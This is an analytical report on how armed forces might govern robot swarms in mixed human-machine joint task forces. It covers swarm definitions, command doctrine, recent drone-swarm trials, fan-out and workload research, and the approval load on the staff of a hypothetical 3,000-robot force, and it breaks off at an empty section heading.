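# Governing robot swarms in joint task forces of people and machines

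## What is a swarm, and what would a mixed task force look like?

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate with one another and that people direct as a group rather than individually. Armed forces want swarms for work that takes many machines at once, such as searching a large area, patrolling a perimeter or overwhelming an opponent's air defences. A mixed task force would put many swarms and far fewer people under one commander. To govern such a force, a state has to settle which decisions people must make, which they may leave to machines, and who answers for the result. Soldiers, engineers and diplomats use the same few words to discuss all this, but often mean different things by them.

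### Many robots are not yet a swarm

"Swarm" has no universally accepted definition. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, proposed a working definition of a swarm as a system of several robots that coordinate their actions to pursue a goal together. The U.S. Army (2019) described swarming in nearly the same terms, as autonomous systems that act as one cohesive unit. Both definitions depend on coordination. Typically, each robot runs its own copy of the software and adjusts to what its neighbours are doing, which it learns from their messages or by sensing their movements.

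In a swarm, the machines coordinate with each other as they work. If a hundred drones are searching a valley for a lost hiker, an operator marks the valley on a map and the drones' software divides the ground among them, then divides it again when one drops out. A hundred drones flown by a hundred pilots are not a swarm, because the pilots do the coordinating. Drones that each follow a flight path planned in advance are not a swarm either, because they don't coordinate during the flight, and when one fails, its strip of the valley goes unsearched.

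Drone light shows also count as pre-planned flights. At the 2018 Winter Olympics the chip-maker Intel flew 1,218 drones, then a world record, and an external computer controlled all of them. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe this as behaviour that looks collective without being collaborative. They allow for borderline cases, since drones in a show may detect one another just enough to avoid collisions. They add that an observer who does not know the algorithms will struggle to tell a swarm from a large group of machines flying at the same time. A news report of a thousand-drone "swarm" is therefore weak evidence that the drones were collaborating.

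Experts disagree on how many robots make a swarm. Some would count two cooperating robots, while others want at least forty. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli argue that as numbers grow, steering each robot becomes impossible and would defeat the purpose anyway, so human control has to shift to the group. A person authorises the swarm to do a task, and the swarm's software selects the robot that does it, for instance by comparing how close each one is and what it carries.

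### Swarms or squads?

Roke, a British defence engineering company, argues in its white paper *Squads vs Swarms* that people apply the word "swarm" far too widely. In its usage, a swarm consists of interchangeable vehicles that all follow the same programmed behaviour. Such a group is easy to enlarge and survives the loss of individual members. Roke thinks a swarm would suit a job like searching a river, but expects harder military tasks to go to "squads", which are mixed teams of vehicles, people and software agents, each with its own speciality.

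The company's example is a nuclear processing site after a natural disaster. A swarm could spread out over the site and send back radiation readings. A squad could do more. Aircraft would survey from a safe distance, wheeled vehicles would map the damage, legged machines would get past the rubble and specialised robots would bring back samples. Some members might still use swarm behaviour for part of the job.

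Roke develops squad software, so it has a commercial interest in the distinction, and it supports its case with illustrations rather than a trial comparing the two kinds of group. Still, the forecast that military groups will be mixed is plausible, and less controversial than the paper's title suggests. The OFFSET programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used both air and ground vehicles, and DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) calls them swarms. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also allow a swarm to contain dissimilar robots, though they note that such swarms are said to be harder to build. The specialists they interviewed disagreed about a similar distinction, between swarming and "teaming", in which each member knows the plan and its own role in it, as basketball players do. Some found that distinction unhelpful.

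Most of this disagreement is about what the word "swarm" means, but one part of it matters to a commander. Roke assumes that people will have little control over a running swarm, and in some cases will only be able to abort the mission, whereas a squad member should ask for human help when it needs it. If that is right, the make-up of a group affects how closely people can direct it. The wider sense of "swarm" is still more useful for questions of command, because the difficulty of directing only the group, when the robots' actions depend on one another, is the same whether or not the robots are alike.

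### When one swarm moves another

Swarms that share tasks, space or data will affect one another. Together they form a system of swarms. Its swarms may belong to different services or work in different domains, such as air and sea.

After a storm, an air swarm might survey a district's roads while a land swarm carries medicine to its clinics. If the air swarm reports that the main road is blocked, the land swarm's planning software might reroute forty vehicles along a track through a village. One officer ordered the survey and another ordered the deliveries, but neither decided to send vehicles through the village. If the air swarm's software mistook a shadow for a landslide, the vehicles would be in the wrong place even though the land swarm worked as its designers intended.

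DARPA's *Autonomous Multi-domain Adaptive Swarms-of-Swarms (AMASS)*, a notice to industry from January 2023, announced a programme to command and control various types of swarms through one common language, with experiments that would gradually add more swarms and harder missions. CNAS's *Killer robot swarms, an update*, an item on the Washington think tank's website, gives the goal as the ability to deploy thousands of autonomous land, sea and air drones against an enemy's area defences. Because the DARPA notice is a call for proposals, it shows what a defence ministry would like to have rather than what its forces can field.

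### The vocabulary of command

A **joint task force** is a temporary force that draws on two or more armed services and serves under one commander for one mission. AIAI's *Joint Task Force*, a glossary entry from an artificial intelligence institute at the University of Edinburgh, reproduces the American definition of 1994, under which the Secretary of Defense or a sufficiently senior commander must set up the force. "Joint" refers to the services, so ten swarms belonging to one navy would not make a joint force, even if some of them flew. The commander works through a headquarters, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Task Force Headquarters* (2018) gives American officers guidance on forming and running one.

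**Command.** The Australian Defence Force's doctrine publication *Command* (2024) divides command into three things a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) and two things a commander does (make decisions and lead). Command belongs to a named individual, never to a group or an institution. Commanders may delegate tasks and authority to subordinates, but they remain accountable for the mission and for the people under them.

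**Control** is narrower than command. It is authority over part of what a subordinate organisation does, and it includes giving direction, receiving feedback and correcting course so that orders are carried out. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli summarise the difference by saying that command settles the "what" and control the "how". In a swarm, software takes over much of the "how", and they suggest that a deployed swarm could be described as exercising tactical control over its own elements. Command does not pass down with that control. The Australian Defence Force takes the position that command depends on actions only human beings can perform, though no one has measured this.

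Under mission command, superiors say what they want achieved and why, and subordinates decide how. The Australian doctrine traces the idea to the Prussian army, which studied Napoleon's victories, particularly at Austerlitz in 1805 and Jena in 1806, and developed an approach that German officers called *Auftragstaktik*. The reasoning is that plans go out of date once an operation starts, and that the person doing the job is usually best placed to make a timely decision. Prescriptive command is the opposite extreme, with detailed orders and strict compliance. Commanders mix the two in practice. Before the attack on Hamel in 1918, the Australian general John Monash gave up his preferred plan for one his subordinates favoured, but once the fighting began he insisted that everybody stick to it.

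Mission command still requires superiors to supervise. Australian commanders must keep checking on progress, and their subordinates must explain back to them how they understand the task. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) report in *Meaningful Human Command* that NATO has made mission command its overarching philosophy, though Western forces differ considerably in how they practise it. Its appeal to anyone with a great many robots is obvious. An engineer on the U.S. Army's swarming project said the aim was to move from operating machines remotely to commanding them.

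Mission command relies on the **commander's intent**, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. For the medicine deliveries it might read, "Keep the clinics open while the district is cut off. Go by road, in daylight, and stay out of the villages. Finish with a week's supplies in every clinic." A driver who finds the road blocked can work out much of what to do from this without calling headquarters. The Australian doctrine advises that an intent longer than a few brief paragraphs is probably too long. An intent this short relies on a reader who can fill in what the commander left out, and it is far from clear that a machine can.

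**Autonomous weapon systems** also have no universal definition. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the most cited definition comes from a 2023 US Defense Department directive and covers systems that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Swarms and autonomous weapons overlap only partly. A swarm that maps roads carries no weapon, a single machine can meet the definition, and an armed swarm falls outside it if the weapons cannot fire until a person approves each target.

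**In the loop and on the loop.** With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human *on* the loop, a person watches and can stop it. If that person does nothing, perhaps because a radio link has failed, the action goes ahead only when the human is on the loop. Writers do not always use the terms this way. Roke applies "human-in-the-loop" to a robot that asks for help when it needs some, which is a much weaker requirement than approval of every action. A person can also be in or on the loop without knowing enough to judge well, and that worry lies behind the diplomatic debate over "meaningful human control".

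### An invented task force

A hypothetical joint task force has 300 people and 3,000 robots. The people come from an army, a navy and an air force. The robots form 30 swarms of 100, with ten swarms each in the air, on land and at sea. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy, but the scale is in line with the thousands of drones that CNAS attributes to the AMASS programme.

The task force has ten robots for each of its 300 people, but those people include mechanics, medics, planners, lawyers and everyone who is asleep between shifts. If a hundred of them are watching robots at any moment, each has thirty to watch. If each robot needed one approval an hour, the staff would receive fifty requests a minute, day and night.

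A single swarm of 100 is reasonable by research standards. OFFSET aimed at swarms of close to 250, although an expert told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli in 2019 that people were still a long way from handling that many intuitively. Having thirty swarms at once is the larger difficulty. Thirty swarms make 435 pairs, and any pair that shares data or space could behave like the survey and supply swarms above. Most pairs will probably never interact, but somebody on the staff has to know which ones do.

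Thirty swarms are also too many for one commander to direct in person. The Australian Defence Force's rule of thumb is that one person can effectively command three to seven subordinate organisations, and can keep track of fewer as a situation becomes more fluid. The example force would therefore need at least one layer of officers between the commander and the swarms, say five officers with six swarms each. Every added layer makes information take longer to travel up and down. The rule of thumb also comes from experience with organisations led by a person, and it may not carry over unchanged to a hundred robots with no officer among them.

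If one of the forty rerouted vehicles injured a resident of the village, people would already have chosen the mission, the district, the equipment and whatever limits the swarms had. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli rightly insist that military decisions are spread over many people and several levels of command, most of them well away from the final act. But no person would have chosen that track, that vehicle or that moment, and quite possibly nobody on the staff would have been watching.

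Under the Australian doctrine, commanders are still accountable for what happens on their watch "regardless of their personal knowledge, contribution or fault". Criminal guilt is a separate and narrower question. Commanders already answer for events they did not see. After a raid in Yemen in 2017, for example, the head of US Central Command publicly accepted responsibility for the death of a serviceman, the loss of an aircraft and, by his estimate, between four and twelve civilian casualties.

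In Yemen, the people on the raid had made choices of their own. Investigators could ask them what they saw and why they acted, and their superiors could retrain or discipline them. In the village there are data logs, designers and officers who set limits in advance, but no subordinate who decided to drive down that track. Under the same doctrine, commanders must know and understand the situation in which their subordinates are operating. The commander of the example force might manage that for the thirty swarms, but can't for each of the 3,000 robots, including the one that hits someone.

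## How far have armed forces come towards such a force?

No armed force has publicly shown anything close to 300 people directing 3,000 robots. The best-documented cases involve one person and three drones. Governments and companies have announced much larger systems, but they often don't say how many people are needed to run one. Some of the largest figures come only from a manufacturer or a state broadcaster.

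Today, armed forces usually need several people for each drone. According to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article of March 2026 carried by The Straits Times, even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it follows a pre-programmed path. At that rate, the example task force would need up to 18,000 people for its 3,000 drones, but it would have only 300.

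Software that replaces pilots can't close the gap alone, because some of those six people maintain the drone rather than fly it. Several of the trials below used drones that destroy themselves in an attack, so they need no repairs afterwards. But the example force also surveys roads and delivers medicine, and somebody has to service the machines that do this work when they come back.

### Ukraine's small swarms

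The clearest combat use comes from Ukraine. In February 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the country's digital minister and now its defence minister, said a dozen Ukrainian companies were working on drone swarms and the first should enter service by the end of the year. One of those companies, Swarmer, reportedly had its first success that September, when one operator controlled a scout drone and two bombers. The operator used the scout to find a target, and the bombers engaged it automatically.

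Swarmer says it has since tested swarms of up to 25 drones, according to The Straits Times, which does not report how many people ran the tests. *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026), an essay for the Washington think tank CEPA, credits Swarmer's software with more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. Fink and Westlake develop such systems themselves. Their figure is for missions, not swarms, so it doesn't show how often one person directed several drones at once.

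Fink and Westlake describe an operator who confirms the target and makes the final choice to engage, while software works out which drone is best placed to continue. That fits the three-drone case if "automatically" refers only to what happened after the operator had picked the target. They acknowledge that once communications start to fail, there may be little chance to correct bad information, so an operator who confirmed the wrong target may be unable to reverse that decision.

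Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, has a more modest system called Pasika ("apiary"). Its drones navigate on their own to an area that people have chosen and circle there, communicating by radio, until the operator tells them to strike targets that he or she has identified. An operator in the 11th Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by the call-sign Samosud, said Pasika had succeeded against massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for individually flown drones. His account is better evidence than the company's marketing, but he gave no figures and had no obvious way of knowing how the assaults would have gone without Pasika.

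Russia's V2U attack drone uses a simpler form of coordination. The drones recognise one another by wing colour and attack in order of priority, so that if one misses, the next can take over its target. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn and lead its followers to do the same. Several machines would then do something that no person ordered, in a group far smaller than any in the example force.

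On 13 March 2026 Russian military commentators described much bigger Ukrainian attacks, with 300 to 400 drones over a narrow front. The Straits Times says only that swarms "may have played a role". Even if the count is right, each drone could have had its own pilot. Human attention is also not the only limit on swarm size. Some Ukrainian analysts thought in March that mature swarms of tens of drones were still two or three years away, mostly because it is hard to build radio networks that let larger groups share data.

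### American trials

In January 2026 the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, released a video from a programme called Swarm Forge. Chip.pl, a Polish technology site, reports that the video showed one soldier supervising three small strike drones as they attacked separate targets with live warheads. The soldier gave general orders, and Nemyx, software from the American company Auterion that runs on each drone, coordinated the attacks according to set priorities. If one drone is lost, another takes over its target.

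Chip.pl calls this probably the first documented lethal attack in which one person controlled several drones. That is hard to reconcile with Swarmer's reported success the previous September, unless Chip.pl does not count that success as documented. The Pentagon's video is stronger evidence than a company's announcement because the customer published it. However, the customer also chose what to release, and the video was filmed at a test range and comes with no record of failed attempts.

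The use of live warheads may well show that the customer trusts the system, as Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, concluded, but that trust is not a measurement of reliability. For command, it matters more that each drone keeps pursuing its task after losing all contact with the operator. This makes the drones harder to defeat by jamming, but it also means that the operator is on the loop only while the link works and cannot call off an attack once it fails.

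The largest recent American demonstration took place on 12 November 2026 at Grafenwöhr, a training area in Bavaria. TV Azteca's *Drones kamikaze*, citing information from the US Army, says that an uncrewed ground vehicle released 18 drones, which formed a swarm and attacked one target autonomously. Another drone had first laid smoke over the target, and soldiers of the 173rd Airborne Brigade made a separate strike with a drone that a pilot steered by camera. The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg's *Армията на САЩ показа как може да изстрелва рояци от дронове (видео)* says the swarm's target had already been picked out, which suggests that a person had chosen it.

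Neither outlet reports how many people supervised the 18 drones. The Army wanted to learn about longer reach, lower cost and keeping soldiers out of danger, and it can learn something about each from a successful strike. But without the number of supervisors, the results from Grafenwöhr don't show that one soldier can now supervise more than three drones.

The same gap appears in the air. On 26 October 2026 several of the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous drones meant to fight beside crewed fighters, flew in formation for the first time and practised air combat manoeuvres. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* notes that Shield AI, which makes the software, did not say how many took part. In an earlier flight an F-22 fighter sent high-level directions to a single drone. The Air Force plans a fleet of 1,000 such aircraft,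 with 500 ready for combat by 2032.

### One operator for a mixed fleet

All the swarms above did one job at a time. The commander of the example force would need to coordinate air, land and sea robots from different manufacturers, and the Pentagon is trying to buy software for roughly that purpose. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for dealing with commercial technology firms, opened a prize competition for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", with awards of up to $100 million. The software should turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions that machines can carry out.

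Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, said in DIU's (2026) announcement that people should be able to state the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want in plain language. He called the human "the ethical decision maker" and said that this person must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". That requirement would be difficult to meet with thirty swarms, even if the software understood every order perfectly.

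The competition proceeds in rounds of increasing difficulty, and companies that fail a round drop out. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators tested the entries live and, rightly, considered whether they reduced the operator's workload. On 19 November 2026 the department announced that it had "advanced" the programme, but Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which relays the statement, gives no fleet size or test result. The department will publish results when the competition ends. Until then, command of a mixed fleet by one operator is still a goal, and it is unclear whether a fleet means five vehicles or five hundred.

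Companies already advertise products of this kind. NextGen Defense describes footage from Scout AI in which the company's software takes human orders, sends out several ground vehicles and launches drones from them. One drone attacks while another watches and produces a report. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports that the French company Thales has begun flight trials of a system for a single operator, and the Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics says it has demonstrated one too. These makers' demonstrations make it plausible that one person can launch such a mission, but they provide little evidence of what that person can do when something goes wrong.

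### China's Atlas

The largest claim comes from China. On 25 March 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a drone system called Atlas. Each launch vehicle carries 48 fixed-wing drones, and one command vehicle can reportedly manage the 96 drones from two launchers. CCTV compared this to flying 100 kites on one string and presented it as one person controlling the whole fleet.

Atlas would also leave more decisions to machines than the Ukrainian systems do. In the broadcast, the system identified the command vehicle on its own from among three similar-looking targets and sent drones to attack it. With Pasika, a person identifies the target. If the Chinese account is accurate, Atlas's software did this, and a mistake could send drones to attack the wrong target.

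No independent source has confirmed the claims about Atlas. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* points out that everything publicly known about the system comes from Chinese state media and experts linked to the state. The figure of 96 drones is a stated capacity, and a test against three targets doesn't establish that 96 flew together. The system may still work, since China has strong reasons to build one, but the broadcast isn't good evidence of how well one person can supervise it.

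### New commands for autonomous systems

The United States has also begun to reorganise its forces around autonomous systems. On 21 April 2026 Donovan, by then head of US Southern Command, which covers Latin America and the Caribbean, ordered the creation of its own Autonomous Warfare Command. *US Southern Command stands up autonomous unit* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the new command will use autonomous, semi-autonomous and uncrewed platforms once it is fully operational.

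By early October the new unit had placed systems at the Guantánamo Bay naval base, where they were already supporting Joint Task Force Western Hemisphere. According to RTVI's *США разместили беспилотные системы на базе в Гуантанамо*, this task force replaced the group that had commanded American strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. It is probably the existing force most like the example force, but how alike they are is hard to judge. América TeVé's *DRONES EN GUANTÁNAMO* notes that official information doesn't specify how far the systems act autonomously and how far people control them, and the only use it describes in any detail is a marine preparing to launch a surveillance drone, which needn't involve a swarm.

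A much bigger organisation is still only planned. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for the whole US military under a four-star officer. The command "remains a concept", with a target date of 1 October 2027, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), although some headlines said that the Pentagon had already created it. Its commander would need Senate confirmation, and some of its intended powers over budgets and purchasing may need new legislation. Each service is also to form a component command, according to Myers and Tucker's *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

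A Pentagon office set up in June oversees the development and purchase of most uncrewed systems, including swarming software. It can set common technical standards and stop a system from entering service, but it has no authority over how forces use the systems in operations. In the founding memorandum, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), Hegseth conceded that the United States had been "slow to field these capabilities at scale". He had some reason to stress the shortfall because he was asking for urgency, but his admission is consistent with the small numbers in the public trials.

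### How far that is from 3,000 robots

The main cases compare as follows. The column for people counts only those directing the robots, not mechanics or other support staff.

| Case | Robots | People directing them | What the software decided | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer in combat, September 2025 | 3 | 1 | How two bombers engaged a target the operator had found | Press reports |
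| Swarmer tests, by March 2026 | Up to 25 | No figure | No details | The company |
| Pasika in combat, by March 2026 | No figure | No figure | Route to a chosen area and holding there | The company and a Ukrainian soldier |
| Swarm Forge live-fire trial, published January 2026 | 3 | 1 | Coordination of attacks on separate targets | The Pentagon and the software company |
| Atlas, broadcast March 2026 | Up to 96 | 1 | Which target to attack, and the attack itself | Chinese state media |
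| Grafenwöhr, November 2026 | 18 | No figure | Coordination of an attack on one target | The US Army |

Strictly speaking, no independent body has measured any of these. If "verified" means that someone other than the manufacturer or a state broadcaster gives the number of robots and the number of people, the largest case is one person with three drones. Swarmer's combat group and the Swarm Forge trial both reached it. Counting robots alone, the largest is the swarm of 18 at Grafenwöhr, on the Army's word. (Research trials such as DARPA's OFFSET are a separate matter, since they tested what might be possible and fielded nothing.)

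Each person on watch in the example force would supervise ten times as many robots as the soldier in the Swarm Forge trial. The staff would also have to supervise them day and night, whereas that soldier supervised one short attack. The 18 drones at Grafenwöhr would make up less than a fifth of one of the example force's thirty swarms. In the village example, one swarm's data changes what another swarm does, which did not happen in any of these cases.

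If CCTV's figure for Atlas is right, one command vehicle can control 96 drones, almost exactly the number in one of the example force's thirty swarms. That would narrow the gap a good deal, but only for a single swarm.

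## How many robots can one person supervise?

The number depends mainly on how much attention the robots need and on whether the person directs each robot or only the group. In American field trials in 2021, one person directed a swarm of more than 100 air and ground robots, some of them simulated. A team of helpers supported that person, and printed tags represented the enemies.

### Fan-out

**Fan-out** is the number of robots that one person can supervise effectively. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich proposed a simple way to estimate it from interaction time and neglect time. Interaction time is how long a person spends on a robot each time it needs attention, and neglect time is how long the robot then works acceptably unattended.

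Fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time

Suppose a delivery robot needs one minute of attention and then drives for nine minutes before it needs more. It takes up one minute in every ten, so one person can look after (1 + 9) / 1 = 10 such robots in rotation. Better navigation software might raise that number to 20 by letting each robot drive alone for 19 minutes. Alternatively, a simpler control screen might raise it to 19 by cutting the interaction to 30 seconds.

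Ten is an upper limit, since a person supervising ten of these robots is busy all the time. Olsen and Goodrich warned that real teams would fall short of it. Someone with more robots has more to remember, so each interaction takes longer. People who don't trust a robot will also check on it before it needs them.

The conference paper *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes the time a robot can manage alone from the time its supervisor thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots a person could supervise. The further a supervisor's estimate was from the truth, the fewer robots that person could handle. If the supervisor of the delivery robots goes back to each one after five minutes instead of nine, the fan-out drops from ten to six. Going back after 14 minutes is no better, because each robot will have stood idle for five.

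The formula's estimate can be too high or too low for swarms. It can be far too low because the formula counts robots one at a time, while a single order can move a hundred of them. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of earlier research, describes experiments in which people gave about as many instructions to a large swarm as to a small one, because they controlled the group rather than individual robots.

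The formula's estimate can also be far too high, because robots that share software, maps and a radio network will often fail for the same reason at the same time. The formula works if the ten delivery robots need help in turn. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, applied neglect times to teams of robots, but their predictions hold only if the robots are independent in certain respects. If a faulty map stops all ten at once, the supervisor still needs a minute for each, and the last robot waits nine minutes. A supervisor whose average workload looks comfortable may therefore be overwhelmed when the swarm most needs supervision.

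### What the OFFSET trials measured

Raytheon BBN, a defence research company, and Northrop Grumman, a defence manufacturer, each led a team that built swarms for DARPA's OFFSET programme and tested them in mock towns on army training grounds. At the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, researchers measured the workload of the people who directed the Raytheon team's swarm. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!", but their data support a narrower answer.

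The person in charge wore a virtual reality headset in a room with no view of the robots, and saw the town as a three-dimensional model. The person launched the stages of a mission plan the team had prepared and added orders, such as surveying a particular building. The software usually chose which robots to send. The robots planned their own routes and flew home by themselves when they had finished.

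Only two people supervised the swarm during the exercise, and both had helped to develop the system. The researchers collected data on twelve shifts, four of which used only simulated robots because of rain. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had between 81 and 93 real robots, and simulated ones brought the total above 100. On the final shift, the team put 140 real robots in the launch area, but two people shared the work of directing them.

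A chest strap recorded each person's heart rate, breathing and posture, while other sensors picked up speech and background noise. An algorithm used these readings to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted scores of 60 or above as overload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked each person to rate their own workload, stress and fatigue.

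Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3%) showed overload, equivalent to roughly half an hour in 17 hours. But the overload came in bursts. On the day senior visitors came to watch, the team tried to send out all its real robots at once, and many of them blocked one another near the launch area. The person in charge stepped in to clear the jams, and about 16% of the estimates from that 35-minute period showed overload.

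The longest continuous period of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It came the next day, when the person in charge was trying to command only 30 simulated robots through a failing radio network. Two people are far too few to establish a general rule, but in this case the network failure made a small swarm more work to supervise than a large one had been when nothing was wrong.

Later on the same shift, some of the drones began falling soon after launch, in the strongest gusts the team had ever flown in. The headset was showing no data from the robots then, and about six minutes passed between the launch and the first attempts to order the drones home. A workload score doesn't capture this kind of failure, because a supervisor can have attention to spare and still be unable to intervene.

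The 3% figure is also uncertain, and the true share of overload could be larger or smaller. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload. Instead, they used an average value from a model of a different job, supervising one simulated aircraft. This is a serious gap because the main task of the people in the study was watching. Adams and colleagues also think that stress made some of their estimates too high by raising people's heart rates.

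One of the two people described feeling "red lined" when they couldn't trust the software to choose the robots. On an early shift that mixed real and simulated drones, the software would assign either kind to an order. Launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered the safety crew, so the person had to pick out the simulated ones by hand. One person can direct a hundred robots only when it doesn't matter which ones carry out an order; otherwise, they have to supervise the machines individually.

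The exercise did not test lawful targeting. Printed tags represented the hostile fighters and the civilians in the town, and the robots identified them by reading the tags' codes with a camera. Nobody had to decide whether a man carrying something was a fighter, or whether an attack would do too much harm to bystanders. Some hostile tags could disable a robot by radio, but a tag can't surrender or pretend to be a civilian. In an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams called the result a first step and not a final solution, which is a fairer summary than an unqualified yes.

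The trials also did not test swarms that affect one another. On the last two days both teams flew in the same town, but DARPA gave each team its own half and the teams had no direct communication. Adams and colleagues expect the work would have been harder if the two swarms had mixed. In the example task force, some swarms will have to share roads and airspace.

### The people behind "one operator"

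In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023), the Northrop Grumman team describes one user controlling even more robots, 174 in total, with 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. According to the paper, earlier research had put the limit at eight to twelve robots per operator, so the team designed its software around giving orders to groups of robots.

That one user had a lot of help. Over several exercises the team settled on five roles, each with about as much responsibility as it found one person could carry:

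- The swarm commander sets the objectives, makes the plan and changes it as the mission goes on, but gives no orders directly to the robots.
- The swarm operator turns the plan into orders for the swarm and reports back what the robots find.
- The swarm health engineer watches the network and the condition of individual robots, and fixes faults remotely.
- The field operations officer runs the launching, recovery and repair of the robots, and is responsible for safety.
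- Field support staff carry, recover and prepare the robots.

(The job titles differ between the teams. The person whom Adams and colleagues call the swarm commander did the work of Northrop Grumman's swarm operator.)

At Fort Campbell one person filled each of the first four roles. Eight or nine people worked in field support, and an engineer from the radio supplier helped with the network. That makes 13 or 14 people for 174 robots, or about 13 robots per person. The Raytheon team's "single human" also had help from colleagues who changed batteries and acted as safety spotters, and from another team member who chose which plans and orders to issue.

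The example force has 300 people. At Northrop Grumman's ratio, it would need about 230 on duty at once for its 3,000 robots, and around 700 to cover three shifts. The comparison is rough and probably a little unfair to the technology, because Taranta and colleagues attribute part of their staffing to short battery life and the experiment's safety rules, and they expect to need fewer field staff as the robots improve. But an exercise of a few hours leaves out much of what a deployed force has to do, such as feeding its people and repairing robots after weeks of use.

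### Attention and trust

Swarms also change size during a mission, as robots fail or a supervisor takes over a colleague's group. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how such changes affect a person's attention. They showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour and rate how hard they had worked.

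When the number of drones changed by only two from one clip to the next, accuracy hardly changed, but workload depended on the direction of the change. After a small increase, volunteers generally found a given number of drones no harder to watch than if the previous clip had shown the same number, and sometimes easier. After a small decrease, they found it the same or harder, as if the effort of watching the larger group had not worn off. Changes of eight or more removed this difference in workload, but accuracy then fell after increases and improved after decreases.

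For the example force, this modestly supports handing over robots in stages. An officer who takes on a second swarm goes from 100 robots to 200 at once, a much bigger jump than any in the experiment. However, the volunteers were watching short clips, and software could often spot a missing drone for them. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. They also conclude from earlier research that there is no single manageable swarm size, because the limit varies so much with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour.

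Having too little work can harm people's performance as much as having too much. The algorithm that Adams and colleagues used can detect this problem, called underload, but it found none at Fort Campbell. That is unsurprising, since the shifts lasted a few hours at most and faults kept occurring. A night watch over 100 robots patrolling a quiet harbour would be a better test.

A related danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. It would be hard to notice in an approval job, because an officer might approve 99 requests out of 100 either because the software is excellent or because the officer has stopped reading them. Hunt and colleagues measured accuracy at spotting a missing drone, and Adams and colleagues measured workload, but neither experiment measured how often a busy supervisor would approve a bad suggestion. A force could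 measure this by including requests it knows to be wrong in its exercises and counting how many the supervisors approve.

### The approval load of the example force

Someone must have time to handle each approval that the law or the commander requires. The table compares two ways of organising this work in the example force. The request rates are invented, so the results are illustrative and not a forecast.

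| | Every robot asks | Every swarm asks |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | 3,000 × 2 = 6,000 | 30 × 6 = 180 |
| Time for each request | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Work arriving each hour | 50 person-hours | 6 person-hours |
| People needed if they never pause | 50 | 6 |
| People needed at 70% load | 72 | 9 |
| People needed for three shifts | 216 | 27 |

The 70% figure leaves some time for talking to colleagues and for sudden rushes. A person who never paused could reach a fan-out of 60 robots in the first arrangement and five swarms, or 500 robots, in the second.

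Approving requests from each robot separately takes 216 of the force's 300 people, leaving 84 for all other work. With one request per swarm instead, approvals take 27 people and leave 273.

Both arrangements have trouble with a sudden rush. If a storm made every robot request help at once, the 72 people on shift would need about 21 minutes to answer them all, even if they did nothing else. If every swarm requested help at once, the nine people on shift would need eight minutes. The robots' behavior while they wait may matter more than how quickly the staff work on an average day.

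Sending requests by swarm instead of by robot saves so much time because people examine much less. In the first arrangement each swarm of 100 robots sends 200 requests an hour, and in the second it sends six, so each swarm request replaces about 33 robot requests. An officer who tried to examine all 33 in the two minutes would have less than four seconds for each. In practice, software would settle nearly all of them and the officer would see a summary.

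In the village example, the land swarm's request might read, "Main road blocked. Send 40 vehicles by another route. Delay 25 minutes." An officer could consider it for the full two minutes and approve it without learning that the other route runs through a village. The officer also wouldn't see the air swarm's picture of the road, in which the landslide might be only a shadow. The air swarm's officer might have the picture but would have no particular reason to connect it with medicine deliveries.

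A better summary would show the village and the picture. But it can't show everything because, as Adams told Oregon State University, giving people every piece of information overloads them. Somebody has to decide beforehand what the officer will see. If the designers leave villages off the screen, the officer can't object to the route, even with few requests and plenty of time to read them.

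## How is command divided among swarms, services and allies?

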